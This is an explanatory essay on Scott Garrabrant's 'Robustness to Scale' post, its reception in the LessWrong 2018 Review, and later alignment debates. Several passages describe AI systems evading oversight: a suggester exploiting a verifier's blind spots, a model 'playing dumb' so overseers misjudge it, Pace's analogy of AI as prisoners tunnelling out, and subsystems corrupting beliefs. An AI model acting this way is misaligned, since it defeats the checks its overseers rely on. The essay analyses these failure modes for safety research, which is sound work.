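# Scott Garrabrant's "Robustness to Scale" and its reception in the LessWrong 2018 Review

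## What Garrabrant's post argues

In *Robustness to Scale*, a short essay published on LessWrong on 21 February 2018, Scott Garrabrant asks whether a plan for making artificial intelligence safe still works if the AI turns out stronger or weaker than its designers expected, or if one part of the AI outgrows the others. LessWrong is a discussion site about reasoning and the risks of AI. Its users later nominated the essay and voted on it in the site's first annual review.

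At the time, Garrabrant worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory behind safe AI. MIRI's *Our Team* page lists his mathematics doctorate from UCLA and names him as the primary author of "Logical Induction" (2016), which presents a method for assigning probabilities to logical statements. More recently, in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen named him as a member of that team at Resolution, a nonprofit alignment research organization that began work in 2026.

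The essay also appears on the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site for specialists that did not exist when Garrabrant wrote. The EA Forum's entry *AI Alignment Forum* dates the beta version to July 2018 and the official launch to 29 October. At launch the site had between 50 and 100 members, who could promote posts and comments to it from LessWrong. Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, so the essay's comments there include those of both professional researchers and general readers.

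An alignment proposal, or scheme, is a plan for building an AI system that does what its designers want. Definitions of alignment vary slightly. The researcher Paul Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what you want it to do. His usual example of misalignment is a system that wants a great many paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) instead defines the problem in terms of behavior, as how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". The difference matters for weak systems, which can try to do what you want and still do something else.

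Capability means how well a system, or a part of it, can carry out tasks, including tasks nobody intended. As a system gets better at finding ways to reach a goal, it also gets better at finding ways its designers would have forbidden if they had thought of them. A proposal is robust to scale if it keeps working when levels of capability change, or at least fails gracefully. Garrabrant doesn't define graceful failure, but he probably means failure that does limited harm. For example, the system might stop or produce nothing useful, and its owners could try again.

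### Scaling up

A proposal is robust to scaling up if it does not depend on the AI being too weak to defeat it. Garrabrant gives two examples of proposals that lack this property.

In one example, the designers have a particular method in mind for the AI's task, but a smarter AI discovers disastrous alternatives that never occurred to them. The designers had judged only the method they expected, perhaps correctly. The AI was safe because it didn't know about the alternatives, and becoming more capable removes that protection.

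In the other example, the designers give an AI an incentive to do one thing, then restrict its options so that the best remaining way of doing it has a side effect they like. A stronger AI finds a way around the restrictions. Garrabrant leaves this abstract, but suppose a firm builds a system to earn money and blocks enough options that the most profitable one left is selling accurate market research. The public benefits from the research, but accuracy was never part of the system's goal. A more capable version might discover that it earns more by publishing a false report and trading on the panic. The firm can ban that too, but it can only ban what its staff can imagine, and the next-best option after a ban is often very similar to what they just banned.

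Garrabrant offers a quick check for problems of this sort, which is to imagine that whatever the AI is optimizing for were actually maximized and see whether the result still includes what the designers care about. In the made-up case, the firm's profit would be as large as possible, but there is no particular reason to expect accurate research in that world. The check is useful because it doesn't require anyone to guess which trick the AI would use.

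Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had earlier proposed a more severe version of the check in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, which the reading list for MIRI's *Embedded Agency* cites alongside Garrabrant's essay. He asked designers to suppose that their AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome at will. If the program would then do something terrible, he argued, it has a bug, however unlikely the scenario. He compared this to NASA learning that a certain alignment of four planets would crash its code and blow up a rocket engine. NASA would not ignore the bug just because no such alignment was due for a hundred years.

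Yudkowsky also gave an example of graceful failure. If the safety plan is for programmers to watch for unexpected gains in power and press a pause button, it relies on the unstated assumption that no gain can happen faster than a programmer can react. His alternative is an AI that detects a new, unvetted capability in itself and pauses until someone approves its use. Such an AI might not be able to do anything useful with sudden great power, but it could at least detect that something strange had happened and suspend itself.

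### Scaling down

A proposal is robust to scaling down if it does not depend on the AI being strong enough to carry it out well. Garrabrant writes that you can't really make a system keep working as it loses ability, but you can perhaps make sure that it fails gracefully.

Garrabrant's example is a system that decides what to do by predicting what humans would think. It takes an action only if it predicts that they would approve. If its predictions are perfect, it takes only actions they would approve of. A weaker system sometimes predicts wrongly, and Garrabrant worries about the effect of these errors when the design combines many predicted humans.

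One reason to stack predicted people is that a hard question may be too much for a single person to judge. A designer might then let the predicted person consult a second predicted person, who can consult a third, and so on. If the system mispredicts one of them, whoever consulted that person takes the mistake as sound advice, and no actual human is present to object. Garrabrant writes that the errors "may multiply", and that the system can end up optimizing for a seemingly random goal.

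Some arithmetic shows how fast this can go, though none of it is in the post. Take a chain of 100 predictions in which each is right 99% of the time, the errors are independent, and a single error spoils the final answer. The chance that the whole chain comes out right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. Now vary the quality of the single prediction:

| Each prediction is right | A chain of 100 is right |
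|---|---|
| 99.9% of the time | about 90% of the time |
| 99% of the time | about 37% of the time |
| 95% of the time | about 0.6% of the time |

A system that is right 95% of the time would look decent to anyone who tested its predictions one by one, but a long chain of those predictions would almost always go wrong. Real chains could do better if later steps catch earlier mistakes. They could also do worse if the system misjudges people in the same direction at every step, so that the errors add up.

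The arithmetic covers only how often the system goes wrong, but Garrabrant is also concerned with what happens when it does. A malfunctioning calculator just gives a wrong number, whereas this system would choose its actions using a wrong answer about what humans want. How bad that is must depend on how good the system still is at acting. If all its abilities had shrunk together, it would pursue its random goal feebly. The dangerous case is a system that predicts people poorly but is still good at getting things done, which is already partly a matter of one ability lagging behind another. A version of the design that failed gracefully would presumably do nothing whenever it was unsure of its predictions, but Garrabrant doesn't discuss remedies.

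### Relative scale

A proposal is robust to relative scale if it does not depend on the system's parts being about equally capable. Garrabrant says this is easiest to see in designs that deliberately set parts against each other. In his example, a "suggester" proposes plans and a "verifier" looks for problems in them. If the suggester grows stronger relative to the verifier, it may find plans "optimized for taking advantage of the verifier's weaknesses".

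The mechanism depends on what the suggester is selected for, which Garrabrant leaves implicit. Suppose it is selected for getting plans accepted. A plan can pass the verifier because it has no serious faults or because the verifier misses them. A weak suggester cannot tell which faults the verifier misses, so proposing plans without serious faults may be its best option. A strong suggester can find the faults that the verifier misses and design plans to exploit them, so the verifier's approval is no longer good evidence about the plan.

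Another calculation, also not in the post, illustrates this. If the verifier wrongly passes one bad plan in every 1,000 and the suggester produces ten bad plans, the chance that at least one gets through is about 1%. If a more powerful suggester produces 10,000 bad plans and the verifier stays the same, about ten should get through on average, and the chance of catching them all is roughly 1 in 22,000. If the verifier then improves a thousandfold, so that it passes one bad plan in a million, the risk from the same 10,000 plans falls back to about 1%. In this toy model the risk depends almost entirely on how strong the two parts are relative to each other, so the property deserves a separate name from robustness to scaling up.

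If anything, the calculation overestimates the verifier's reliability. It treats bad plans as random draws, each with the same small chance of getting past the verifier, but Garrabrant's suggester searches for plans with exactly the faults the verifier can't detect. An error rate measured on ordinary bad plans is a poor guide to how often those plans would get past. One of them might have the same effect as the 10,000 random plans in the calculation.

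The definition covers imbalance in either direction, although Garrabrant only describes one. A verifier that became much more capable than the suggester might reject every suggestion, which would make the system useless but seems like a graceful failure.

Garrabrant compares subsystems of one AI with each other. A human who supervises an AI is not a subsystem of it, so the post does not describe that case. Putting a person in the verifier's place is a natural extension, and the same reasoning seems to apply, with the added difficulty that nobody can scale up the person to keep pace with the AI.

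### The closing argument

Up to this point the essay consists of definitions and thought experiments. A definition can be handy or clumsy, but it can't be false, and the examples describe what may happen to imaginary designs. Garrabrant reports no experiment and offers no proof, and he doesn't name any published scheme that fails. The predictions come in the last paragraph, where he says that he becomes "very worried" on hearing a proposal that does not feel very strongly robust to scale. He attributes part of the worry to a picture of how AI will develop. Set out in steps, with the fourth one supplied because he leaves it unsaid, the argument runs like this:

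1. AI capability follows a logistic curve, and we are still very early on it.
2. So, as developers scale up capability, large differences can eventually arrive very quickly.
3. So people will actually build the scaled-up versions of today's designs, and the partially scaled-up ones.
4. A proposal that is not robust to scale may break in those versions, and break badly.
5. So a proposal that lacks strong robustness to scale is a reason for serious worry.

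A logistic curve is S-shaped. It is nearly flat at first, then steep, then nearly flat again as it approaches a ceiling. Being early on the curve means that most of the climb is still ahead, but it doesn't determine how long the climb will take. A curve that takes two centuries to climb has the same shape as one that takes five years, so "very quickly" in the second step is a further prediction that doesn't follow from the first. Someone could accept that AI has a long way to go and still expect designers to have decades to replace a scheme before it breaks. Garrabrant gives no data for either step.

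Without the brief aside about partially scaled-up versions, the argument would support only the demand for robustness to scaling up. Garrabrant does not say what he means by "partially", and two readings are plausible. He could mean systems of middling strength, in which case a scheme that needs near-perfect predictions has to get through a period when its predictions are merely good. Or he could mean systems whose parts have grown unevenly, which would involve relative scale.

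Garrabrant also states his conclusion mildly, describing his own state of mind about such proposals rather than claiming that every one of them will fail. Near the start, he says that the purpose of the post is "to communicate, not to persuade". He allows that it may be right to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with broad, roughly human-level ability or better) that is not robust to scale, as long as its builders realize that they are doing so. This differs from Yudkowsky's view that a predictable failure at unlimited power is a bug to fix.

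Garrabrant makes his other concession in the final sentence. He says robustness to scale is very difficult, so we may have to depend on systems that don't have much of it and "be careful not to push them too far". This advice is practical, but it assumes that the people running such a system know roughly how capable it is and at what level their scheme breaks, and that they will stop short of that level. If capability rises as fast as Garrabrant expects, they may have little time to learn either.

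## How the 2018 Review judged the post

In November 2019, when Garrabrant's essay was 21 months old, the LessWrong team asked the site's users which posts from 2018 had stood the test of time. The team's announcement, *The LessWrong 2018 Review*, argues that upvotes and comments mostly arrive while a post is new, and that both encourage clickbait and controversy. A careful post may get few comments because there is less in it to correct. A year or more later, readers know whether they kept using a post. The team wanted to reward people who had written posts that stayed useful, and to print the best posts in a book. It also wanted a clearer picture of what the community believed, since some posts get upvotes because everyone agrees they are true and others because they are more like "exciting hypotheses".

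The Review had three phases. From 20 November to 1 December 2019, users with at least 1,000 karma (a score that builds up from other readers' votes) could nominate a post by describing how it had been useful to them. A post needed two nominations to advance, and 75 of the more than 2,000 posts from 2018 did. Anyone could then review those 75. The team suggested that reviewers discuss how a post had been useful, how it connected to other work, how it could be improved, and whether it was "epistemically sound" (roughly, whether its claims were well supported). Voting came last and closed on 19 January 2020.

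### What people wrote about it

A moderator had already promoted Garrabrant's essay to LessWrong's curated section. In a notice under the essay, the moderator called it "a short and sweet concept" that cut through confusions and disagreements they had had about AI. Curation was the highest reward the site then offered, but the team admitted in its announcement that this wasn't a very high bar, and that it curated posts when it thought they made a good point.

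During the Review, the essay received three nominations, one formal review and a one-line comment from the user Buck. All were favorable, although one nominator had doubts about how well the essay introduced its concept.

That nominator was Vaniver, who still relied on robustness to scale to explain why the kind of research MIRI does is useful and why people should do alignment work early. Vaniver didn't spell out the connection, but presumably the reasoning is that a safety method that works on today's systems may break on much stronger ones, so testing on today's systems is not enough and somebody should work on the theory before the stronger systems exist. This is the only testimony in the Review that clearly depends on Garrabrant's claims about the world as well as his terms, because using the idea to justify a line of research requires thinking the danger it describes is real. The comment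 is evidence that one person found the argument convincing, but it gives no new reason to believe it.

Vaniver had the concept before reading the essay and didn't know whether anyone had learned it there, but valued the post for turning an idea circulating in conversation into a clear reference. So at least part of the credit for the concept's usefulness belongs to people who were already talking about it in 2017 or earlier. The essay did give new ideas to one commenter who wasn't an AI researcher, and who wrote in the original discussion that the risks of scaling down and of relative scale "hadn't even been on my radar".

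Another nominator, habryka, wrote that asking how robust a design is to "various ways of scaling up" had become one of his "go-to hammers" for evaluating alignment proposals, and that he had found it very useful. This is stronger testimony than general praise because it describes a specific and repeated use. But habryka mentions only scaling up. He also doesn't name a proposal that he rejected or changed as a result, so readers can't check whether the test led him to sound judgments.

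Raemon, the third nominator, was more hesitant. In his first comment, he said that the essay may have been relevant to his own thinking, but that he was more interested in how relevant the concept had been to people who think about alignment professionally. In a second comment, he said that when he began writing the first, he felt he hadn't directly got much use from the post. Then he reflected on "Beyond Astronomical Waste", a 2018 post by Wei Dai, and realized that robustness to scale had been "a fairly important concept" in some of his other thinking. He doesn't explain how. The change of mind is believable, since people often absorb an idea and forget where they got it, but a request for nominations might also encourage such memories.

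Two of the three nominators, Oliver Habryka and Raymond Arnold (who posts as Raemon), helped run the Review. Ben Pace lists both among his colleagues on the LessWrong team in *The LessWrong 2018 Book is Available for Pre-order* (2020). The rules excluded team members from the awards, but their nominations are still weaker evidence that the post was widely used than nominations from two outsiders would have been.

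Buck's comment appears below Raemon's first comment on Garrabrant's essay and reads like an answer to the question about professionals. Buck says only that the terms introduced by the post are great and "I use them all the time". Buck gives no example, but this is the most direct statement that someone had adopted the vocabulary.

Vanessa Kosoy's formal review is two sentences long. Kosoy praises the essay for adding to the vocabulary for discussing AI risk, and says that a common vocabulary matters for passing on knowledge, productive debate and clear thinking. The review contains no criticism of the concept and no discussion of the predictions in the essay's closing argument.

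Kosoy's review could be this short because the essay mostly offers definitions, which a reader can approve of without a long argument. Other posts about AI got rougher treatment. One reviewer of "Realism about rationality", a post that doubted whether a clean mathematical theory of intelligence exists, rebuilt the case against that post from scratch. Nobody did anything similar for Garrabrant's essay. Some commenters had questioned parts of the concept when it first appeared, but no reviewer took up their objections.

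In the nomination phase, the team asked nominators how a post had helped them, so someone who had tried the concept and found it useless had no reason to write a nomination. The three nominations show that the concept had some committed users, but not what share of readers found it useful.

Frequent use also doesn't show that the test gives correct answers. Suppose habryka had applied his question to 20 proposals and concluded that 15 of them would break at higher capability. Checking his conclusions would require building stronger versions of those systems, or proving something about them, and comparing the results with his judgments. None of the people who wrote about the essay in the Review had done this or claimed to. Their testimony is good evidence that several people used the terms, but it barely supports the claim that a proposal that fails the test is unsafe.

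### The vote and the book

The organizers first planned to have users rate each post from 1 to 10. In December 2019 Pace suggested a different system in *Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review*, and the team adopted it. Each voter had 500 points to spend across the 75 posts. The first unit of strength on a post cost 1 point, the second cost 2, the third cost 3, and so on. A vote of strength *w* therefore cost

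1 + 2 + 3 + … + *w* = *w*(*w* + 1)/2 points.

A vote of 5 used 15 points, for example, and a vote of 10 used 55. A vote against a post was supposed to use as many points as an equally strong vote for it. On one real ballot, a vote of −30 against "Realism about rationality" used 465 points, which fits the formula (30 × 31/2 = 465). The strongest possible vote was 31, which used 496 points. A voter could also spread the points evenly and give every post a 3, using 450.

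Each additional vote for a post uses more of the voter's budget than the last, which is meant to make people reveal how much they value each post. If every vote used the same amount, a voter would do best to use the whole budget on one favorite. Because the amount rises, a first or second vote for another post eventually becomes a better use of the budget than one more vote for the favorite.

Garrabrant's essay scored 74 points and tied for 15th of 75 posts with Jameson Quinn's "A voting theory primer for rationalists". Pace's *2018 Review* (2020) also ranked the 20 posts about AI separately, and the essay came sixth. "Embedded Agents", which Garrabrant wrote with Abram Demski, came first in both rankings with 209 points.

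The team also published separate totals for Alignment Forum users, which put the essay ninth of 75 posts, with 40 points. These points seem to be part of the overall 74, which would mean that more than half of the essay's support came from people with some standing in the field. That makes the result a little more informative than the overall rank suggests. The higher rank probably also reflects these users' greater interest in AI posts, since several others moved up in the same list.

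In December 2020, the LessWrong team put the essay in print in *A Map that Reflects the Territory*, a set of five pocket-sized books called *Epistemology*, *Agency*, *Coordination*, *Curiosity* and *Alignment*. According to Pace, the set contains 41 of the top-voted essays, along with some comments, reviews and extra material. "Robustness to Scale" is in the *Alignment* volume, right after an exchange between Alex Zhu and Eliezer Yudkowsky about Paul Christiano's iterated amplification scheme. The placement makes sense because the short essay is about how to judge such schemes.

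Pace wrote that the editors arranged the *Alignment* volume to motivate the subject for people who knew nothing about it, though he warned that they would find it tough reading. The essay became part of an introduction, a role Vaniver had been unsure it suited. Its inclusion adds little evidence of its quality, because the editors used the vote as their guide and a post tied for 15th was very likely to be among the 41 selected.

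### How far to trust the ranking

Only 59 of the 430 eligible users voted, a self-selected group of about 14%. The median post received votes from 17 people. If 17 people voted on Garrabrant's essay, their votes averaged a little over 4, and a vote of 4 used only 10 of a person's 500 points. The score would then reflect mild approval from a small group, perhaps including a few stronger fans.

With so few voters, one person could change a post's rank considerably. Pace estimated that a change of 10 to 15 points could move a post about ten places, and he trusted the ranking only to within about ten places. Scores were especially close around 15th place. Ten points fewer would have dropped Garrabrant's essay to a tie for 22nd, and ten more would have lifted it to a tie for tenth. A single voter could make that difference with 55 of their own points. The ranking is fairly good evidence that voters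 put the essay in the upper half, but much weaker evidence that they preferred it to the post in 20th place.

The team also made two technical mistakes. First, for half of the voting period, the site listed posts by number of nominations, starting with those that had two. Around 15–30% more people voted on the posts at the top of the list than on the others. Garrabrant's essay had three nominations, so it probably missed this extra attention. Second, the software deducted too little from voters' budgets for negative votes, effectively giving them one free unit against each post they voted down. The team corrected the ballots of 18 users who had gone over budget because of this. A few posts moved by one place and a smaller number by two or three. Pace thought that both errors had small effects compared with the ordinary noise of a small vote, which seems right.

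A harder problem is that many users, as *Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review* acknowledges, "can't personally tell which posts are good or bad" when the subject is alignment. Pace's answer was partly that they could rely on people they trust. That is reasonable advice for a reader, but it makes the vote less useful as evidence. If ten people vote for an essay because they trust the same researcher, their votes carry roughly as much information about the essay as that researcher's opinion does.

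The organizers had also planned to have voters judge separately whether a post seemed useful and whether it seemed epistemically sound, but the ballot combined the two into one number. One participant in the discussion of the voting system tried rating the posts on two scales. The two ratings were almost always the same or nearly so, and the participant worried about a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality spreads to the other. A voter who used Garrabrant's terms every week might have given the essay a high score without considering whether AI capability follows a logistic curve.

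After the results came out, one of the organizers raised a related worry in the comments under *2018 Review*. The vote had felt more like "ranking posts by prestige" than ranking them by truth or usefulness, although the organizer thought prestige mostly went together with those qualities on LessWrong. The clearest sign was "Affordance Widths", which finished last with −142 points. The organizer thought its basic model was true and attributed the score to voters who didn't want its author represented in the book. Nothing so extreme happened to Garrabrant's essay, but reputation can also raise a score. Voters could see his name, and he was a professional alignment researcher and co-author of the winning post.

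Another commenter compared the vote totals with the posts' karma and found a correlation of only 0.36, or 0.43 without "Affordance Widths". So voters did more than repeat the 2018 upvotes, though some may still have been voting for authors rather than posts.

The organizer suggested replacing the single score the following year with separate questions, such as whether voters had thought about a post's ideas in the past year, whether the ideas seemed important, and how they felt about the post's epistemics. Going by what Buck and habryka wrote, Garrabrant's essay would probably have done well on the first question, but it is much harder to guess how voters would have rated its epistemics.

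## Objections to the concept and the replies

Most of the criticism of Garrabrant's concept is in comment threads, some from 2018 and some from years later. The critics disagreed about whether all three kinds of robustness deserve attention and how much growth in capability a safety plan has to survive, but none argued that a plan can ignore capability altogether.

### Scaling down

In 2018, a commenter with their own alignment scheme wrote that they were less interested in scaling down than in scaling up. They saw no strong reason for concern if designers can test a component and confirm that it is well above the level at which the whole system would fail.

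That is a good answer when the component has a fixed job and designers can test it on that job. It is weaker for Garrabrant's example of a system that stacks predictions of humans. If one wrong prediction in a chain of 100 spoils the answer, and the designers want the chain to be right 99% of the time, each prediction has to be right about 99.99% of the time. To be 95% confident of that, the designers would need about 30,000 tests without an error, and showing that the component is "well above" the required level would take several times as many. The tests would also have to resemble the questions the system will face later, which may be too hard for any one person to judge, so it isn't clear who would mark the answers.

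Another commenter doubted that weak systems fail gracefully if left alone, comparing dogs to scaled-down humans. A guard dog may bite an intruding police officer whom a person would recognize by the uniform. Owners therefore train or leash the dog, and the commenter suggested that a weak AI might similarly need something more powerful to approve its actions. This would probably help, but it would depend on the overseer remaining more powerful than the system it oversees.

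The researcher Adam Shimi also used to think little of robustness to scaling down, but for a different reason. He explained why in *Robustness to Scaling Down*, which he published in July 2022 as part of his work at the AI safety company Conjecture. The idea had seemed to him like a criticism of people whose solutions worked in the limit of perfect ability, and nobody had such a solution. He changed his mind when he noticed how often people in the field argue that the whole alignment problem reduces to one subproblem. His test is to suppose that researchers solve the subproblem well but not perfectly, and ask whether the argument still works.

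Shimi's main example is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model. Some researchers had argued that if people could read everything an AI was thinking, they would catch every bad plan before the AI carried it out. He accepts this for the sake of argument. But if the tools are very good rather than perfect, they may miss some of the AI's relevant thinking, and the argument gives no reason to expect safety in that case. He objects to the conclusion that nobody needs to work on anything else, not to interpretability research itself.

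Shimi applies the same test to the claim that aligning many AIs with many people reduces to aligning one AI with one person, because the aligned AI could work out the rest. He thinks the AI could do this only if it learned what its user would want after ideal reflection and pursued it. An AI that follows instructions without killing its user is a much more modest achievement, and he expects us to build one long before we build the more ambitious kind, if we ever do.

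A reader objected that Garrabrant's definition concerns an AI that is less than perfect, whereas in Shimi's interpretability example the researchers' own method is imperfect. The reader could imagine a method that tolerates an imperfect AI, but found it hard to see how a method could tolerate its own flaws, and asked for an example. Shimi conceded that there was "definitely one big difference" between the two uses. He explained that they coincide in Garrabrant's example because the AI itself carries out the alignment scheme, so a flaw in either is also a flaw in the other. He also said that he had meant an unambitious version of a method rather than a broken one. For example, researchers might have tools that detect only certain dangerous behaviors, such as deception, along with a theory of which behaviors to look for. The reader said that this cleared things up.

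Shimi's version is a good test of arguments, and people can apply it without a complete solution. But it measures how much of a research program gets finished, not how capable a machine is, so its usefulness does little to rebut the 2018 commenter. The commenter's point about verifying a component still holds wherever designers can do the verification.

### Relative scale

The 2018 commenter was also ambivalent about relative scale. Designers can often measure the relative capabilities of a system's parts, and they may have theoretical reasons to expect a balance. As an extreme case, the commenter's own scheme probably needed only the assumption that a model does not get much better in a single gradient update, one small adjustment during training. Presumably a slightly older version could then keep a newer one in check.

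Someone replied that assuming slow improvement isn't enough for an asymmetric game, in which the two sides need different skills. A model could improve slowly at both tasks but still improve faster at proposing plans than at finding faults in them. If the assumption also rules out that gap, it is much stronger and needs its own defense.

The gap could become large even if every step is small. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each update makes a model 0.2% better at proposing and 0.1% better at checking. After 5,000 updates, the ratio of proposing skill to checking skill would have grown almost 150-fold. The commenter agreed that asymmetric games are the interesting case, and that an assumption as weak as the one in the example is rarely enough for designers.

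Shimi made a related objection in a 2021 comment on Garrabrant's essay, before he wrote his own post about scaling down. He wasn't convinced that robustness to relative scale is as fundamental as the other two kinds, because he saw no general reason to expect parts of a system to differ significantly in power. He thought this was especially true of adversarial training, where designers train both parts with the same approach. He still found the question interesting and acknowledged that some proposals might depend on the answer.

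Parts of a system trained the same way can end up unequally strong if one has an easier job. *Subsystem Alignment* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) gives an example from ordinary machine learning, the generative adversarial network. One network produces fake data, such as images, and the other tries to tell it from real data. Training can fail if either network gets too strong, because the weaker one no longer receives a useful signal about how to improve. Engineers knew of this problem years before Garrabrant's essay. One commenter in the 2018 thread said that machine-learning researchers think about scaling down and relative scale more often than scaling up, because those problems come up more in current work.

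The example shows that parts can grow unevenly, so Shimi's expectation of balance is too optimistic as a general rule. But Garrabrant also worried that the stronger part would use its advantage to get bad plans accepted. The example doesn't show this, because a network that stops learning wastes time and money but doesn't exploit anyone.

### How much growth a scheme must survive

People in these threads disagreed about whether designers need a scheme that never breaks as an AI gets stronger, though nobody disputed that a scheme can break this way. Abram Demski and Rohin Shah discussed the question at length around the end of 2020, when Shah was reviewing one of Demski's proposals in his weekly *Alignment Newsletter*.

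The proposal was a follow-up to Demski's *Learning Normativity*, a research agenda about teaching machines what people mean by "should". In it, AI systems select improved AI systems, which go on to select others. To limit the danger, Demski used quantilizers. A quantilizer doesn't take the best-scoring option. It picks at random from the top fraction *f* of a set of options that its designers trust on the whole. If a fraction *p* of the trusted options are catastrophic, then the chance of picking a catastrophic one is at most

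*p* / *f*,

because at worst all the catastrophic options score well enough to be in the top fraction. If one trusted option in a million is catastrophic and the quantilizer picks from the top 1%, the risk is at most one in 10,000. But Demski's scheme repeats the selection again and again, and he acknowledged that the bound seems to get worse each time. If the risk could really grow a hundredfold per round, three rounds would take it from one in a million to certainty. He hoped that better judgment in later rounds would make up for this, but he had no argument that it would do so by enough.

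Demski wanted a method that would keep working however capable the AI became. Shah didn't accept that one was necessary, though he would have been delighted to have it. He preferred that developers notice when a method stops working, fix it, and carry on. One version would give an AI a list of approved situations and have it fall back on a safe default everywhere else. If the method failed to scale, the AI would be too restricted to finish its task, and the developers could lengthen the list. This is close to what Garrabrant calls failing gracefully. Shah recognized that this approach works only if developers get the chance to fix the method, so it wouldn't work for an AI that behaves well until nobody can stop it.

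They agreed about one method that works now and would fail later. Systems that learn from human choices often assume that people pick better options more often than worse ones but sometimes slip. In the standard model, called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of choosing option *a* is proportional to

*e*^(*β* × *U*(*a*)),

where *U*(*a*) is how much the person values the option and *β*, a positive number, is how reliably they choose. Under this model a more valued option is always more likely. If most people make the same mistake, a system that applies the model strictly must conclude that they want the mistaken outcome. Demski expected a very capable system to reach dramatically wrong ideas about human values this way. Shah totally agreed, and his answer was to update the model as the system scales up.

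Their real disagreement was about whether developers would know when to do that. Shah imagined a system five times as intelligent as a human, "whatever that means". Its developers could inspect its thinking, test it in hypothetical situations, and use earlier versions to help understand it. He thought any bad optimization they missed would probably have little effect.

Demski replied that a tool suited to a system with five times human intelligence only helps if the system is actually at that level, which its performance on tasks may not reveal. GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, imitated people moderately well, but it could imitate a great variety of them, in some sense better than any one person could. Demski described it as "playing dumb". If developers underestimate a system, the earlier versions they rely on to examine it may not be capable enough to do so.

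In response, Shah said he probably shouldn't have used the figure of five. He restated his claim in terms of computing power, model capacity and data, saying that researchers could perhaps develop techniques that keep working as these grow by *N* orders of magnitude, where *N* doesn't depend much on the starting point. If *N* were 3, for example, a technique that worked on one system would still work on a system trained with a thousand times the computing power, and developers would have until systems reached that scale to find a replacement.

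Measuring scale by computing power is an improvement, because developers know how much they used even if they can't say how intelligent the resulting system is. But they still need evidence about *N*, and whether a technique breaks depends on the system's capabilities rather than the computing power used to train it. If a tenfold increase in computing power brings a modest gain in capability in one generation and an enormous one in the next, *N* won't stay constant. A commenter under Garrabrant's essay had made a similar point about complex systems, in which properties that look independent of scale usually hold only across some orders of magnitude.

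Demski found it difficult to make strong arguments about how a scheme will behave at a particular scale, unless people can already test it at that scale. But he conceded that strong arguments meant to hold at every scale are also hard to make. Shah's argument against demanding unlimited robustness is stronger, since a standard that no known scheme meets can't help anyone choose between schemes. But Demski's question about measurement remains, and it applies equally to Garrabrant's advice not to push a fragile system too far.

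Shah had defended a similar position a year earlier in reply to Ben Pace's *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019). Pace argued that making AI systems easier to understand can make them more useful without making them any safer. He compared such systems to prisoners doing jobs around a prison. If the guards start watching office block 17, they can reward good work and punish plotting there, but prisoners who planned to dig a tunnel in that block will dig it in block 18 instead. The guards get more useful work done, but a determined group can still escape. Pace also argued that anyone who patches one flaw and then relaxes is implicitly assuming that nothing much smarter than they are is looking for the next one.

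Shah's answer was that people should avoid creating the determined prisoners in the first place, and he listed several ways that things might turn out well:

- The problem proves too hard, and people coordinate to avoid building such systems.
- Very capable systems turn out not to have explicit goals.
- AI makes people more capable too, so no AI is ever far ahead of them.
- People solve alignment for a small step up in intelligence, and each generation of AI helps design the next.
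- Simple patches turn out to be enough, though Shah didn't much like this argument.

He accepted that any plan for powerful AI needs some of the care that goes into security. Developers who rely on a detector to catch hostile behavior before it develops need great confidence in the detector. But in his picture, nothing is working against the detector yet. The danger is that it misses something by chance, which then grows into an adversary that is hard to correct. Developers therefore need a very low failure rate rather than a defense that could hold off a superior opponent.

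Another commenter answered that Yudkowsky also wants to avoid creating adversaries, but wouldn't want a safety plan to assume that this is easy. Shah agreed that a plan without that assumption would be better, other things being equal, but thought it would take a lot more time and effort. He considered it an empirical question whether there is enough time. He hoped that early failures would be small enough to learn from.

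Shah added that his whole reply assumed continuous progress, and that he would be much less optimistic if he expected sudden jumps. Garrabrant predicts at the end of his essay that large differences in capability can eventually arrive very quickly. Readers who accept that prediction have good reason to reject Shah's plan of repairing methods along the way, and much more reason than readers who expect slower progress. Neither offered measurements of how fast capability would rise.

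### The effect on people with unfinished ideas

One commenter worried more about the test's effect on people who took it seriously than about whether it is correct. They imagined someone with a bright but flawed idea reading Garrabrant's essay, realizing that the idea doesn't scale, and discarding it, when more experienced people could have rescued part of it. A proposal that fails at higher capability might still be safer than existing ones in some respects. The commenter thought its inventor should publish it anyway and point out where it fails.

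Commenters discussed Garrabrant's caveat that builders may knowingly choose a system that isn't robust to scale. One commenter hadn't meant to accuse him of telling people to keep quiet unless their ideas scaled perfectly. Another complained more generally that when an author opens by acknowledging a criticism, it can be awkward for readers to press it.

The caveat answers the objection to Garrabrant's stated view, but it doesn't settle how readers will behave, especially since he ends the essay by saying that proposals without strong robustness make him very worried. A newcomer could easily remember that worry and forget that the caveat allows such proposals. Nobody in the thread knew of anyone who had dropped an idea for this reason, although such cases would be hard to find.

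Another comment suggests a way to use the test without discarding any proposals. The commenter, who had designed oracles (AI systems that answer questions while confined so that they can't otherwise affect the world), said the designs are robust to scale if the assumptions about confinement hold, and fail if they don't. Knowing this about an imperfect proposal is useful because other researchers can see which assumption to attack or strengthen.

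### Subsystems in "Embedded Agency"

Demski and Garrabrant used the concept of relative scale in November 2018 in "Embedded Agency", their series about agents that are part of the world they reason about. Such an agent consists of smaller parts that may work against each other.

In the version on MIRI's website, Demski and Garrabrant describe a deliberately crude agent with two subsystems. One aims for accurate beliefs, and the other uses those beliefs to track how well it is achieving its goals. If the goal-seeking subsystem becomes too much more capable than the other, corrupting the beliefs may be easier for it than improving the world. It would then register success while achieving nothing. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that designers should avoid creating parts with different goals, and that an agent shouldn't rely on outsmarting its own parts without a strong account of why it always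 can.

They also discuss how such parts could arise. An agent that builds houses may hand the stairs to a subsystem, which could pursue stairs at the expense of the house. Or designers may search through a huge number of programs for one that performs well, and find one that contains an optimizer with its own goal. Shimi's expectation that the parts will be balanced is least convincing for search, because nobody chose the parts or trained them to match.

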